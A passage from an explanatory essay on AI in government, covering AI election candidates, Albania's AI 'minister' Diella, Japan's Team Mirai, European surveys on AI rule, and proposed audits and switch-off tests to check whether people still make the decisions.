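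These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth or worldwide, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also describes how early choices can become very hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge the country would use. By the time voters object to an AI system, courts, tax offices and hospitals may all depend on it. And while people strike when they lose their jobs, they have much less reason to protest against an advisor that they like and that is usually right.

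### AI candidates

Several candidates have claimed to offer voters an AI in place of a politician. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve". A chatbot would discuss policy with residents around the clock, and Endacott, if elected, would vote in Parliament as they wished. He won 179 votes. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor the same year and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Officials put only Miller's name on the ballot, and he won 327 votes in the primary.

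If Miller had won, he would have held the legal power and could have ignored VIC whenever he liked. OpenAI, the company behind the model, also had power over VIC. During the campaign, it said it had acted against such uses of its technology because its rules did not allow political campaigning.

Earlier attempts did no better. Nasi describes Andrew Gray, who used software to find points of agreement among residents of a constituency in northern England and promised to vote accordingly. He received 99 votes. SAM, a chatbot in New Zealand, was supposed to run in the 2020 election, but the project collapsed before then.

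### Albania's minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a "minister". He said it would manage and award all public tenders, and that the tenders would become completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that the government did not explain how people would supervise Diella. Part of Rama's case was that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee, while Albania is "a country of cousins", according to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

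Diella began as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government never planned to leave procurement to Diella alone. A year after the announcement, Diella had no ministry, staff or budget, and the tender system was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Nobody had named a person legally responsible for it.

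Rama's claims have become more modest. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. He has since presented a new system of centralised purchasing. According to the government's Media and Information Agency in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support each step but people will still make the decisions. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, Rama announces a second AI system for procurement and promises that losing bidders will be able to check the whole process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

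In a video for the same launch, Diella's avatar claims more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). These were all services to citizens, and procurement was still a future task. Yet the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026) says everything passes through Diella. On this evidence, Diella has the title of minister but works as a government help service.

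The people behind the system have attracted more suspicion than the software. Prosecutors suspect that the heads of the state agency that built Diella rigged tenders for a criminal group, according to an investigation summarised in 24 Orë's *OCCRP*. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. One businessman says kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about the agency's contracts. The manual checks Rama promised will achieve little if losing bidders are afraid to complain.

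The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, has also had difficulty getting Diella removed. She says she agreed to appear as a website assistant, not as a minister, and is suing for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her case continue, Τα Νέα reports.

### A party that uses AI to listen

Japan's Team Mirai makes a smaller claim for AI and has had more success with voters. Its founder, the engineer Takahiro Anno, came fifth of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024. During that campaign, an AI avatar answered 8,600 questions on a 17-day livestream. AI answered more than 20,000 questions during his 2025 campaign for the upper house, where he won a seat. His party took 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

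The party is building an app in which people can ask about bills and give their opinions, which AI then organises. Its legislators promise to base their questions in committee on what people say, according to *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*. Anno and his colleagues still cast their own votes, and the public can remove them at the next election. But software that sorts thousands of comments also affects which concerns legislators notice. The party could guard against this by publishing the original comments beside the AI's summary, so people could see what it left out.

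### Do people want AI instead of politicians?

Support for AI rule depends on the question. In a 2019 survey by Spain's IE University, Nasi reports, almost a quarter of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". When the question was about replacing politicians with digital avatars, 23% were excited and 77% were worried. These figures add up to 100%, so there seems to have been no neutral option.

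In 2021 the university asked about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI with access to people's data. This time 51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against. The two surveys asked different questions, so the results don't show that support doubled in two years. The 2021 proposal also meant fewer politicians, and some people may have liked only that part. The remaining politicians would still have been able to outvote the AI. The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six percentage points.

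Other research in Nasi's review is less favourable to AI rule. People considered European Union decisions illegitimate if an AI alone made them, and preferred a combination of human judgement and algorithms. Germans were sceptical about AI in high-level politics but more willing to accept it for administrative tasks. None of these respondents had lived under an AI government, so their answers may reflect their opinion of today's politicians more than a considered view of AI rule.

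### Tests of who decides

A government that relies on AI advice could record how often officials overrule it, but the rate alone says little. As on Habermolt, where users rarely corrected their agents, a low rate could mean good advice or careless checking. Auditors could tell the difference by planting mistakes. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which auditors have made 50 deliberately wrong:

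| | Planted mistakes rejected | Other recommendations rejected | Total overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 40 of 50 | 20 of 950 | 60 |
| Office B | 3 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 60 |

Both offices overrule the AI 6% of the time. Office A catches most of the planted mistakes, while office B rejects good and bad advice at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. The auditors would have to remove the planted mistakes before anyone acted on them.

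Tests can also measure whether people can decide without the AI. Officials could handle a random sample of cases unaided each month, and an independent panel could compare their decisions with those from earlier years. The Polish clinics noticed their doctors' decline because the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI. Voters could take a similar test by explaining a ballot measure in their own words after using an advisor and switching it off.

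To find out who sets the agenda, a parliament could publish the source of each bill and option. If members chose among five versions of a housing law and an AI wrote all five, a free vote would show only which of the AI's ideas they preferred. It would be useful to track the share of final decisions that a person first proposed and the AI had not recommended. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how large a part AI plays in making policy and how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

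Removing an AI system from government requires the legal power to switch it off and another way to do its work. A department could test both by running without the AI for one week a year and publishing what went wrong. A department that kept postponing this test because the disruption would be too great could no longer remove the system in practice, even if the law allowed it. If Diella stopped tomorrow, Albanians would probably lose a convenient way to get documents, while officials would go on awarding contracts. If "Core Central" stopped, every government in its world would be in trouble at once.
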